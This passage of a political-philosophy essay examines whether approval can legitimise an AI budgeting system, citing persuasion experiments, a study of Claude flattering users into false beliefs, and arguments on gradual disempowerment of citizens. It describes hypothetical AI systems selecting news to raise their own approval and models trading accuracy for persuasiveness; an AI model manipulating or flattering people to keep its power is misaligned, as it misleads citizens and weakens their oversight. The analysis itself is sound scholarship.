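Aytac suggests a narrower principle, under which people's acceptance would fail to count only if the power alone created it *and* the rulers exercised that power over those people, directly or indirectly. Acceptance produced by indoctrination in compulsory schools would still not count, nor would support that depends on censorship.

The shaped country seems to fail the narrower test too, because the system selects everyone's news. But Aytac assumes that when a state dominates people, somebody intends it. The shaped country's ministers may only have told the system to raise approval, and they may read the same selected news as everyone else. If domination requires intention, the country might not count as a case of it. For AI, it is better to leave intent out of the test, as with capture.

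### Rossi and the author who reviews his own paper

Some critics think Williams relied on morality after all. Hall (2015), in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*, defends Williams's account of legitimacy against this charge, but Rossi (2024), in *Critical Responsiveness*, accepts it and thinks Williams's principle ultimately rests on the ideal of not being in another person's power. Rossi also discusses the political theorists Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene, who follow Max Weber in thinking that power can produce its own acceptance and still be legitimate, as long as rulers act in line with people's values. They argue that realists have no grounds for adding Williams's further demand.

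Rossi replies that people can identify badly formed beliefs without any moral premise. A journal editor would be reckless to rely on a review by the paper's own author, even if she thought the author honest and the practice fair, because authors are unreliable judges of their own work. Powerful people are unreliable judges of their own power for the same reason, and they tend to distort how others see society, whether or not they mean to. Rossi cites the official stories about ethnic origins that were used to support apartheid in South Africa, which historical evidence easily disproves.

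A flaw in the origin of a belief doesn't make the belief false. The author who reviewed his own paper may still have written a good paper. Rossi concludes only that people have some reason to withdraw support that rested on the flawed belief. In the country where the system shaped people's approval, this means setting aside the 80% approval figure and looking for other evidence about whether the budgets are good.

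Rossi acknowledges that his argument has radical consequences, since it casts doubt on many widely accepted hierarchies, including states and families. Williams wrote about cases where power is the *sole* reason for acceptance, but the shaped system raises approval partly by making people better off, so its power over the news would seldom be the sole reason people accept it. Rossi looks for *significant* distortion instead, but doesn't say how much distortion is significant, which makes his test hard to apply.

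Courts judge a faulty election by whether the fault changed the result, and the same test can be applied to a vote on renewing the system. If 66% would support the system without the selected news, it would win renewal anyway. If only 47% would, the selection has decided the result. In the 66% case, the government might still be wrong to manipulate people, but it could truthfully say that a majority wanted the system.

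### The fox and the grapes

Approval can also rise without anyone interfering with the news. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. People stop wanting what they can't have, without choosing to or noticing. He asks why satisfying people's wants should guide public decisions if limits on their choices have already shaped those wants. A government could satisfy people by helping them get what they want, or by leaving it out of reach until they stop wanting it.

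Some changes of this kind are not suspect. A fox that had tasted the grapes and found them sour would have learned something about them. Elster also distinguishes adaptation from deliberately changing one's desires, as when someone who can't afford to travel sets out to enjoy her own town.

Ten years after the dependent country handed over its budget to AI, a voter who was 18 at the time tells a pollster that she wouldn't want officials to write it. She may have studied the old budgets and found them worse. But no official can write one now, and she may instead dislike the idea because that saves her from wanting something she can't have. Neither she nor the pollster can easily tell which explanation is right.

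She is satisfied with the system, but she hasn't chosen it, because in year ten she has no alternative. Voters in the open country have one, so if they renew the system, their satisfaction is much better evidence that it suits them.

It can be condescending to tell contented people that their preferences are adaptive. They know their own lives, and resignation to something unavoidable may be sensible. But a government can test whether their preferences are adaptive without overruling them. It can make the alternative available again and ask them what they prefer, and anyone who still prefers the system can vote for it. To do this, the dependent country would first have to spend seven years rebuilding its staff, and a satisfied public is unlikely to demand that.

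### When better services raise approval

Suppose that in another country, with independent newspapers, support for the system also rises from 62% to 80%, only because the usual wait for a hip operation has fallen from a year to three months. Read literally, Williams's principle would disqualify this approval too, since the system's power shortened the waits and the shorter waits produced the approval. It would also disqualify any other support a government earned by governing well.

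The version about understanding gives a more sensible result. If a man in this country asks why he approves of the system, he finds that his mother got her operation nine months sooner than she would have before. This gives him no reason to change his mind, because the cause of his approval is also a good reason for it. In the shaped country, part of the cause is that the system hid unfavourable stories, which is not a reason to approve of it.

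| Case | What produces approval | Does it survive an understanding of its causes? | Is there a workable alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Public argument and experience | Yes, as far as people can check what they hear | Yes |
| Better services | Shorter waits | Yes | Only if officials can still write a budget |
| Shaped | Better services and selected news, in unknown proportions | Only the part due to better services | Possibly, but people learn about it from the system |
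| Dependent | Good budgets, with nothing to compare them with | Largely | No |

The two tests can therefore give different results. People whose hospitals have improved may have good reasons to like the system and still be unable to choose anything else. Their approval would pass Williams's test, but by Elster's test it can't substitute for a choice.

The open country passes both, although its voters are influenced too. Newspapers slant the news, and the parties that favour the system will exaggerate its benefits. But these voters can compare several sources with different interests, while voters in the shaped country get all their information from one source that has an interest in their approval.

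### How far an AI system can change people's minds

The case of shaped approval assumes that an AI system can produce approval. The closest experimental evidence comes from conversations rather than news feeds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

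Talking to the AI changed opinions more than reading a 200-word message from it, by 41% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% for its GPT-4.5. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point on the scale, even when the model knew the person's age, party and initial views. This is mildly reassuring, since a file on every citizen may not make a government system much more persuasive.

Developers' choices mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also built a program that predicted which of several replies would be most persuasive. Using this program made a small model that anyone can download at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A ministry, a supplier or an opposition party may therefore be able to obtain persuasive AI.

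The most persuasive instruction, which was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, also made some models less accurate. In the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. The false claims don't seem to have persuaded people, because another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims.

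### AI against champion debaters

These experiments didn't show whether AI was better at this than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped to choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points relative to a control group that chatted about a non-political topic. The AI models moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

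Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed by 4.1 points. The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI reply as briefly and slowly as the debaters did, so its advantage apparently came from the volume of claims.

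That makes it hard to say whether the AI was persuading people or manipulating them. Honest persuasion uses facts and arguments, and people who hear more of them may end up better informed. But the total number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was giving them false information. If claims persuade people equally well whether or not they are true, people's own judgement affects their opinions less than they think.

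The AI affected behaviour as well as stated opinions. In another of the experiments, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

But the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 conversation partners who rated their opinions again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

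### From an experiment to a referendum

In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who opposed a position before talking to the AI supported it afterwards. If 48% of the invented country's no voters switched to yes, and no yes voters switched to no, support would rise from 62% to 80%, which happens to be the figure in the shaped case.

This is unlikely to happen in a real electorate. Every no voter would have to talk with the system for about fifteen minutes and respond like a paid volunteer who had signed up for such conversations. Some people in the experiments would also have changed their answers without any persuasion. In a real campaign, opponents could use AI too, and voters would hear from friends, relatives and colleagues they already trusted. The experiments used text between strangers, so they can't show how an AI system would fare against people the voter trusts.

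The effects fade, which suggests that one conversation wouldn't keep approval high for years, but a system seeking renewal would need the effect to last only until polling day. The experiments also don't show what daily contact would do. It might renew the effect each time, or people might grow tired of it.

Neither set of experiments tested whether an AI system can persuade people to keep it in power. Voters might discount its arguments, as they would a minister's case for his own promotion, but only if they knew the arguments came from the AI. Participants in the 2026 experiments weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. Even knowing may not be enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

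This makes Williams's test hard to apply with a poll. A government could tell everyone how the system had selected their news, ask again, and find support unchanged. People might have good independent reasons for their approval, or they might have kept the belief even after learning where it came from. The test is whether they would still have a reason to accept the system, which can't be determined from a poll alone.

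### Conversations that users rate highly

Rewarding an AI for winning approval can also cause trouble when nobody has instructed it to persuade. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. A version of Claude classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. In a check, more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one step of human ratings on a four-step scale.

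Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, but under 1% of those about software. False beliefs most often arose because Claude flattered users by agreeing with what they already thought. Users often encouraged this by asking for more confirmation.

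Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. A program trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes favoured the riskier reply too. Training a system on such ratings would, to some extent, reward it for weakening its users' judgement.

The ratings can be read in other ways. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and the researchers accept that some users may really want to defer to an AI. A risk is also not the same as harm. The study found signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, though it would have missed anyone who never came back to mention it. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In effect, they had applied Williams's test to their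 own acceptance and found that it failed.

These were mostly private matters, and though the study doesn't show that Claude changed anyone's politics, it shows why a high approval rating is a poor safeguard for a budget system. Flattery that misleads a user about a quarrel with her brother could also earn the system a good rating from a citizen who wants to hear that her country is doing well.

### Measuring what the news feed adds

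The country where the system selects the news could measure how much of the system's 80% support comes from that selection. A university could choose 4,000 households at random and, for a year, give half of them news picked by human editors from several independent newspapers. If, at the end, 80% of the households with the system's news supported it and 47% of the others did, the selection would account for 33 points of support, give or take three, and the system would probably lose a renewal vote without it.

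Households that got the editors' news would still talk to neighbours who got the system's, so the trial would probably understate the effect. The editors would have their own slant, and supporters of the system could fairly ask to see what the editors had left out. But the trial would give both sides a number to examine instead of an argument about whose approval is genuine. The university would have to choose the households, count the answers and publish the result without using the system, because using it would create another power loop.

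## How political opposition weakens without being banned

If the university's trial found that selected news added 33 points of support, somebody would still have to act on the finding. In a democracy that is usually an opposition party, which can publicise the result and promise to change the news system if it wins. None of the five invented countries bans opposition parties, but these parties could still lose much of their ability to do this.

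### What an opposition is for

An opposition criticises the government, checks its claims, and offers voters an alternative government. Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* (1971) calls the freedom to do this "public contestation" and treats it as separate from the right to vote. When Dahl wrote, the Soviet Union had universal suffrage but almost no contestation, while Switzerland had extensive contestation but excluded women from national elections. He thought the right to take part loses most of its meaning where nobody may oppose the government.

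Dahl also listed eight guarantees that a large democracy needs. The dependent country keeps seven of them, including free speech, fair elections and the right to form parties. It loses the eighth, institutions that make policy depend on votes and other expressions of preference, because its parliament can no longer write a budget.

In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?* (2024), the political scientist Adam Przeworski calls a regime democratic if and only if people are free to choose and remove their governments. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* explains the reasoning behind his best-known line, "democracy is a system in which parties lose elections". A defeated government could try to use the army and the police to stay in power, but it leaves because it expects another election under the same rules and might win that one. This standard is demanding. As of 2008,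 68 countries had never changed their ruling party peacefully through an election, according to LSE's *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states* (2014).

A country with an AI budget system could meet Przeworski's standard and still have no effective opposition to the system. Governments could still lose elections, but the next cabinet would receive much the same budget from the same software. *Political Opposition and the European Union* (Mair 2007) describes this kind of problem using three terms from the political scientist Otto Kirchheimer. Classical opposition attacks a government's policies but accepts its right to govern. Opposition of principle rejects the whole system of government. The "elimination" of opposition occurs when parties compete for office but no longer disagree about anything important.

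### Governments that tilt the contest on purpose

Elected governments have often weakened their opponents deliberately. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way describe regimes in which elections are the real route to power but the government abuses the state to gain a large advantage. It might send tax inspectors to an opposition newspaper or give the ruling party most of the airtime on public television. The opposition can still win, as it did in Serbia in 2000, but it needs a much larger margin than it would in a fair contest.

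Some of these measures look democratic. Przeworski mentions that Silvio Berlusconi in Italy and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey both made it possible or easier for citizens abroad to vote, apparently because each expected to gain from it, though Berlusconi turned out to be wrong.

Even established democracies can slide this way. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* names Hungary, India and Poland among those that did in the 2010s. But a government that tilts the contest takes visible steps, such as passing a media law or dismissing a judge, that its opponents can campaign against. Poland's opposition did so, and the ruling party lost its majority in 2023. Under an optimising government, opposition can weaken even when nobody has done anything to complain about.

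### Arguing with a system that has the numbers

A shadow minister has fewer advisers than the minister, so she relies on outside help such as a university's forecasts, a retired official's article or a leaked memo. In the dependent country, most of this help has disappeared along with the experts. The AI system may also learn from tax returns and medical records that parties cannot legally see. If it wrongly predicts that an opposition plan would cut median income by 0.4%, the party can't show that the figure is wrong.

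Suppose the opposition wants to keep the forty rural clinics, which would reduce growth in median income by a tenth of a percentage point. The party could reasonably argue that the clinics are worth it. But the government can truthfully say that its opponents' plan would make the country poorer, and the opposition has no official figure for the clinics' benefit to weigh against that loss.

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, writes that when decisions are the outputs of an objective function, "dissent is not illegitimate; it is irrelevant." He compares this to Alexis de Tocqueville's soft despotism, in which a gentle government spares citizens from having to judge for themselves. His conclusion that the chance of AI helping democracy on balance is "effectively zero" goes well beyond his evidence. Parliament could still adopt the clinics party's budget,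 so the party isn't irrelevant, but it has to win the argument on a measure that leaves out its main point.

Many disagreements about values never reach parliament because a setting in the AI system has already resolved them. Parties ought to differ, for example, on how much income to give up for an extra year of life. Once the system contains a figure for this, the question comes up again only when somebody asks to change the figure. It is harder to campaign against a figure in a configuration file than against a decree, which Albania's opposition could at least challenge in court, though it lost.

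Mair argues that critics of a particular European Union policy either submit or turn against the EU itself. Citizens can vote for the European Parliament, and it represents them, but they can't organise an opposition that might replace the EU's government. If he is right, an AI budget system that people had no ordinary way to oppose would produce long periods of agreement, followed by parties whose only policy is to switch it off. A voter who wanted a somewhat different trade-off between income and health would have nobody to vote for.

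### Grievances that never meet

People join a party when they find that others have complaints too, and that the same government is behind them all. They seldom join because of one broken promise. A system that detects each complaint early and deals with it will keep many people from joining, mostly by doing what a good government should do.

Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) governed from 1955, and by the late 1960s many city dwellers were angry about pollution and poor welfare. Left-wing candidates won Tokyo and other large cities, and Tokyo introduced free medical care for the elderly. The LDP then passed 14 pollution laws in a single session in 1970 and made medical care free for the elderly nationwide in 1973. In *Crisis and Compensation* (1988), the political scientist Kent Calder describes how the party gave benefits to discontented groups when it felt threatened. Japanese voters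 got cleaner air, and they also saw that voting for the opposition had worked. If an AI system had addressed these problems in 1965, voters would have had clean air sooner, but the opposition would not have won those cities or built a record of governing them.

A system may also remedy only as many grievances as its objective requires. Suppose five groups each make up 20% of voters, and each has one grievance. Remedying these would cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of public money, or 15 in all. People approve of the system if it has remedied their own grievance. A system rewarded for keeping majority approval remedies the three cheapest, for 6 units, and leaves the other two. The remaining 40% of voters are still free to speak, march and vote. But the same three groups are the cheapest majority the next year, so the system leaves out the same two groups again.

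An opposition party could promise to help everybody. If all groups share the cost equally, each now pays 1.2 units and would then pay 3, so 60% of voters would pay 1.8 units more for nothing. A shrewder party could drop the second and third groups and offer the first group its remedy plus a payment of slightly more than 1 unit. The first group would come out ahead and would form a majority with the fourth and fifth groups.

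Human parties constantly win over each other's supporters in this way. In "Pluralism and Social Choice" (1983), Nicholas Miller argued that this competition helps keep democracies stable, because losers can hope to join a later majority. But a system that tracks opinion every day would detect the first group wavering and could offer it something before the election. The 40% lose permanently only if the system reacts faster than its rivals.

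The result also depends on what the system is rewarded for. If every additional supporter counted, it would go on to help the fourth and fifth groups whenever it had the money. A system rewarded for total welfare would remedy every grievance where the benefit exceeded the cost. Given the benefits below, it would help all five groups with a budget of 15 units, but with only 6 it would have to choose which groups to help.

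| Group | Cost | Benefit | Majority-approval system | Total-welfare system with 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Remedied | Remedied |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Remedied | Not remedied |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Remedied | Not remedied |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | Not remedied | Not remedied |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | Not remedied | Remedied |
| Total benefit | | | 9 | 17 |

The welfare system does almost twice as much good for the same money, but it leaves 60% of voters with a grievance. An opposition party could unite those voters and win an election. It would have more trouble justifying a different way to spend the 6 units, because every alternative lowers total welfare as the system measures it.

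### A state that needs its citizens less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that states have served their people largely because they needed them. Their argument has four steps:

1. States have depended on citizens for taxes, work, military service and everyday obedience. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper treats this dependence as a main reason why governments became more responsive.
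2. Human officials and soldiers can also refuse orders, and the possibility of revolt limits what any ruler can do.
3. AI could produce most of the taxable income, do the administrative work, and run much of the police and army. It could also help a state to predict unrest and stop it early.
4. Governments would then lose less by ignoring people. Citizens might still vote, but their votes would have little connection with what the state does.

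A tax protest by workers puts less pressure on a state that relies less on taxing wages. Suppose a country raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If workers withhold a tenth of those taxes, the state loses 6% of its revenue and has to negotiate. If wage taxes supply only 10% of revenue, the same protest costs it 1%.

The paper's main real-world comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people. Carnegie Endowment (2008) credits the Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy with introducing the concept in 1970, but presents Kuwait as a difficult case for it. Oil supplied 93% of Kuwait's revenue in 2007/8, yet the country did not fit the usual picture of a passive, autocratic oil state, because its elected parliament regularly challenged ministers. In 2024, the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for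 up to four years. Kuwaitis had kept a real opposition for decades without funding the state through taxes, but they had little leverage to stop him.

Statistical studies also disagree about whether resource wealth hinders democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and did not find that oil and minerals promoted dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) re-examined the data and found that oil did hinder democracy after the 1970s, when governments took much of the revenue from foreign companies. This suggests that AI's effect on democracy depends heavily on who receives the profits.

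Institutions that exist before the money arrives also matter. Norway, for example, was already a democracy when it found oil. *Resources and Responsiveness* reports wide agreement that domestic institutions are crucial to whether resource wealth does political harm. It defines an "exit option" as a chance to withhold fiscal, military or electoral support from those who govern. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI weakens the fiscal and military options, so citizens would have to rely more on elections just as opposition parties were finding it harder to compete.

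Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, accept the rentier comparison and propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. They say that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which can't be right for Saudi Arabia, a high-income country. The mistake matters because rulers with oil money can be generous, so their subjects may have money but no leverage. A token tax would help to pay for public services, but the state would still depend less on its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues themselves raise the problem that people who live on redistributed AI profits need the state more than it needs them.

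In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-enabled coups*, largely accepts the argument about states, but he thinks power would pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners. He doesn't see why those people would lose it too unless their AI systems were misaligned. He adds that people could have AI systems to represent their political interests, and that society could respond to problems as they appeared. Kulveit replied in *Also very rough response* that formal power can become empty, as it has for the British king, though the state still collects taxes in his name. Another participant in the discussion objected that kings lost their powers through rebellion and execution, which does not look gradual.

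This dispute matters a great deal for humanity's survival but much less for democratic control, which citizens lose either way. Davidson's suggestion that society can respond later is more relevant here. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly notes that voters could ban AI from critical sectors or license the companies that use it. But they would need a party able to propose such a law and defend it despite its drawbacks.

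Automation might also strengthen opposition. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that self-government has always suffered because citizens have too little time, and that machines which take over work free some of it. The paper doesn't predict that people will use this time for politics, since they may spend it on anything. Still, with more free time, more people could join parties, and a party that had lost its professional experts might need those extra members.

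### Japan, Mexico and Singapore

In several countries, one party has stayed in power for decades without banning its rivals. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) held office without a break until 1993. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its predecessors held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Singapore's People's Action Party has governed since 1959 and won 87 of the 97 elected seats in 2025 with about 66% of the vote.

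Kenneth Greene's *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) explains how this happened in Mexico. The ruling party, the PRI, could use state companies and public jobs to pay for campaigns and reward supporters. Joining the opposition meant giving up a career, so it attracted mainly people with unusually strong convictions. They built parties whose views were too far from those of ordinary voters to win. The PRI seldom needed fraud, because these advantages had usually decided the result before election day. When governments sold off state companies in the 1980s and 1990s, the party lost much of its advantage, and eventually it lost the presidency.

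Ethan Scheiner found in *Democracy Without Competition in Japan* (2006) that Japanese towns depended on money from the national government, so ambitious local politicians joined the party that controlled it, the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). This left the opposition short of experienced candidates for parliament, even when many voters were tired of the LDP.

Singapore's governing party has delivered rapid growth, good housing and little corruption, and many people vote for it for those reasons. It has also sued opponents for defamation, and before the 1997 election it promised to renovate housing estates first in districts that supported it. The party's vote share alone does not show how much each of these contributed to its support.

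These histories support the claim that a shortage of money and capable people can keep an opposition weak for a generation. They are less helpful on how an AI system would behave. The PRI wanted to stay in office and spent public money to do it, whereas a budget system needn't favour any party. A change of government could also end the ruling party's dominance in Japan and Mexico, but in the dependent country the system would outlast the change, since the winners would need it as much as the losers did. Greene's explanation probably applies most directly to the experts. A talented young economist has little reason to join a party that wants people to write the budgets if nobody expects that ever to happen.

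### Opposition parties with their own AI

One reply is that AI could leave the opposition stronger than it is now, because opposition parties can use it too. A model that can draft a national budget for the government can also draft one for its rivals, so a party with ten staff might do work that once took hundreds. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose several remedies, including AI delegates that argue for people's interests.

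An opposition party could probably draft its own proposals, but it would also need the data. Parliament could give every sizeable party the right to run the official system on the official data, without seeing confidential records, and to set its own objective. The Netherlands has a precedent. Since 1986 a public body, the Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis, has calculated the effects of parties' election programmes for those that ask. Voters get comparable figures, and small parties get help they couldn't otherwise afford. Critics complain that parties adjust their programmes to suit the bureau's models.

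Parties could then compete over the system's objective. Each could set a value on an extra year of life and publish the resulting budget. This would make some disagreements clearer than they are now, when parties promise both prosperity and good hospitals. It would also restore classical opposition, because a voter could reject the government's priorities without wanting to scrap the system. But someone who thinks the objective leaves out what matters most would still need a party that can make its case without a numerical score.

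### Satisfied or unable to object

Opposition may be weak because people are content with their government. A government that shortens hospital queues and keeps taxes down deserves to win, and voters have no obligation to support its rivals. If every country with a weak opposition is counted as oppressed, the theory becomes impossible to disprove.

Voters who don't protest may still disagree. For decades, Mair writes, European leaders rarely asked voters about integration and took their silence for agreement. When France and the Netherlands held referendums on a European constitution in 2005, only 45% of French voters and under 40% of Dutch voters voted yes. Even in Luxembourg, where turnout was 90%, the yes vote was just 57%. Mair accepts that some voters were really objecting to the euro or to Turkey's possible membership, but one would expect that from people who had no earlier chance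 to object.

The difference between satisfaction and incapacity is easiest to see when something goes wrong. Imagine two more countries, Farley and Garrow, where 25% of voters support parties that want a different budget. In both, the system makes a serious mistake and median income falls by 3%.

| | Farley | Garrow |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition support before the mistake | 25% | 25% |
| Opposition support a year later | 44% | 27% |
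| Turnout at the election before the mistake | 70% | 70% |
| Turnout at the election after it | 71% | 54% |

When Farley's voters stopped being satisfied, they had an alternative to vote for. Garrow's voters were just as unhappy but stayed at home. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a similar reaction to automated welfare decisions, in which administrators treat criticism as a challenge to their authority and citizens become resigned or resist in scattered ways. Garrow's figures could have another cause, such as a foreign crisis that voters didn't blame on the system, so a researcher would also want to ask people why they hadn't voted.

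Other evidence of the opposition's strength is available in good years. If the same groups always go without, as in the five-group example, the opposition is failing to build new majorities. If opposition parties sometimes win cities, as they did in Japan, they can still recruit people who know how to govern. Researchers could also ask the government's supporters whether any other party could do the job. If most say no, the opposition is much weaker than if most say yes but prefer the current government.

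Opposition parties can also weaken because voters are satisfied with the government. Przeworski warns that a majority may back a government that gives it what it wants while that government makes itself impossible to remove. An AI system could become so without planning to, because donors, recruits and journalists drift away from parties that seem unnecessary, and the parties can't quickly win them back. Parliament should therefore check the opposition's strength while voters are still satisfied. It could give the largest opposition party the official data and six months to produce a full budget, and the statistics office could publish the mistakes it found.

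## Whether endorsement makes the outcome legitimate

Suppose a country's voters consented to an AI system's power under good conditions, its officials can still write a budget, and its largest opposition party has just shown that it can too. According to premise 4 of the endorsement argument, the system's power is then legitimate, because the people freely authorised it and can withdraw that power. Philosophers disagree about whether authorisation is what makes power legitimate, and some think an excellent system wouldn't need it.

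Legitimacy in right is a right to rule. On most accounts, a government that has it may make and enforce rules, and people ought to obey even when they think a rule is mistaken. A government can be legitimate and still write a bad budget, while a gang has no right to collect money even if it spends it on a school. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics of automated decisions often invoke legitimacy without drawing on political philosophy, and confuse it with other tests of power. Software that calculates benefits is inaccurate if it gets payments wrong and unfair if it underpays women, but neither fault settles whether the agency had any right to let it decide.

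### If consent creates the right to rule

The most direct defence of premise 4 has three steps:

1. Nobody is born with a right to command other adults.
2. A ruler can therefore get that right only from the people who will have to obey.
3. A people gives it by authorising the ruler in a free vote.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), Estlund disputes step 2 with a plane crash example. A flight attendant who knows what to do orders an unhurt passenger to help with the injured, and he refuses to take orders from her. Estlund thinks he is under her authority anyway, because it was wrong to refuse and a wrongful refusal can't release him. A supporter of AI-managed governance might say the same about people who reject a system that would save many lives. But the passenger has no reasonable grounds to doubt the attendant, and her authority ends when the rescue does. People can reasonably doubt a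 budget system, which would govern them for years.

The 38% who voted no are a problem for step 3. They are bound by the result because they had an equal say in it, so anyone who defends premise 4 by appealing to consent also needs a principle of fairness to explain why the result binds these voters.

Consent also has to give the right to govern to someone who can answer for its use. Two of Albania's constitutional judges thought a minister had to be a human being for much the same reason. An AI system can't resign or stand trial, so voters can sensibly authorise only a government that uses the system.

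### If good results create it

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes authority as a service to the people under it. His "normal justification thesis" is that someone normally has authority over a person if that person would act better on the reasons she already has by treating the authority's directives as binding than by deciding for herself. Suppose a farmer has to decide how much water to take from a shared river to keep her crops alive without ruining the farms downstream. She gets the balance right in six years out of ten on her own judgement, and in nine out of ten by following the water board's limits. By Raz's test, the limits bind her whether or not she agreed to them.

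An AI system that wrote better budgets than parliament could therefore gain authority without a vote, and would lose it if its budgets got worse. A referendum would at most be evidence of the system's quality.

Raz's view gives such a system only limited authority. He accepts that authority varies from person to person, so an expert pharmacologist may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs. In a 2006 article he also limits the test to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Few people would let even an expert with an excellent record choose their husband or wife. Deciding for themselves may also matter more when citizens settle how much their country spends on old people rather than schools. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects to the test itself. Someone who ignores a brilliant financial adviser is foolish, but she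 doesn't wrong the adviser, who never had a right to her obedience.

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argues that a defendant shouldn't have to accept a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence or couldn't follow it, and that an electorate whose choices can deprive people of their liberty or property owes them the same competence. He suggests experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by people who know more, for example by giving extra votes to those who pass a test of political knowledge. In another of his options, which resembles Multivac, everyone would vote and take a short quiz, and statisticians would then estimate what the same public would have chosen if fully informed.

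Brennan says his principle disqualifies the incompetent but does not entitle the competent to rule. It would count equally against a parliament that kept using a terrible budgeting method and an AI system whose mistakes nobody caught. Applying the principle also requires an agreed measure of competence. Engineers can supply one for flood walls, but no exam can show who is right about how much income people should give up for an extra year of life.

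### The magical decision box

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applies an argument from results directly to AI:

1. People should judge policies by their society's fundamental moral values, and the first purpose of politics is to find those values.
2. Governments should carry out the policies that are best by that standard.
3. In certain scientific, economic and social matters, AI is better than people at finding and enacting those policies.

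It seems to follow that AI should have the power to make policy in those areas. To test this, Sætra imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give it goals and limits, and it returns policies. It has outperformed human experts in rigorous tests without a major error, but nobody can reconstruct its reasoning. He would use the box if God had made it.

The defence is shallow partly because it is conditional. Sætra doesn't think today's AI could run such a government, and says readers can treat the paper as null and void until some AI can. The closest evidence he offers is modest. In one simulation, an "AI Economist" designed taxes that raised productivity and reduced inequality, and in another project people helped design the algorithm for a food donation service. He also insists on backup arrangements, supervision of the system, and human control over society's basic goals,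 which make his technocracy look much like the open case.

In reply to the usual objections, he argues that politicians already rely on experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and that they can judge an AI system by its results, as they judge economists. On equality, he argues that everyone would be equally free to debate society's values and equally excluded from working out the policies. He adds that politics might even become easier to join if it dealt only with basic values.

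The weak point is the division between values, which people would choose, and policies, which the AI would choose. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar et al., 2026) notes that there is no established science for deciding which goal to optimise. Sætra would leave that to the people, but the values people can agree on, such as "longer lives", are too general to produce a budget. Somebody still has to decide whether a year of life is worth €50,000 or €100,000. Sætra himself says that technical issues are also political, and the more of them people settle, the fewer are left for the AI.

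AI systems also differ from the box in having makers who can shape them. Sætra accepts that putting AI in power in a sense gives power to its creators, many of whom are trying to maximise profit. According to the University of Oslo, he also argues that people who think human involvement in politics is really important may need to develop new and stronger defences of it.

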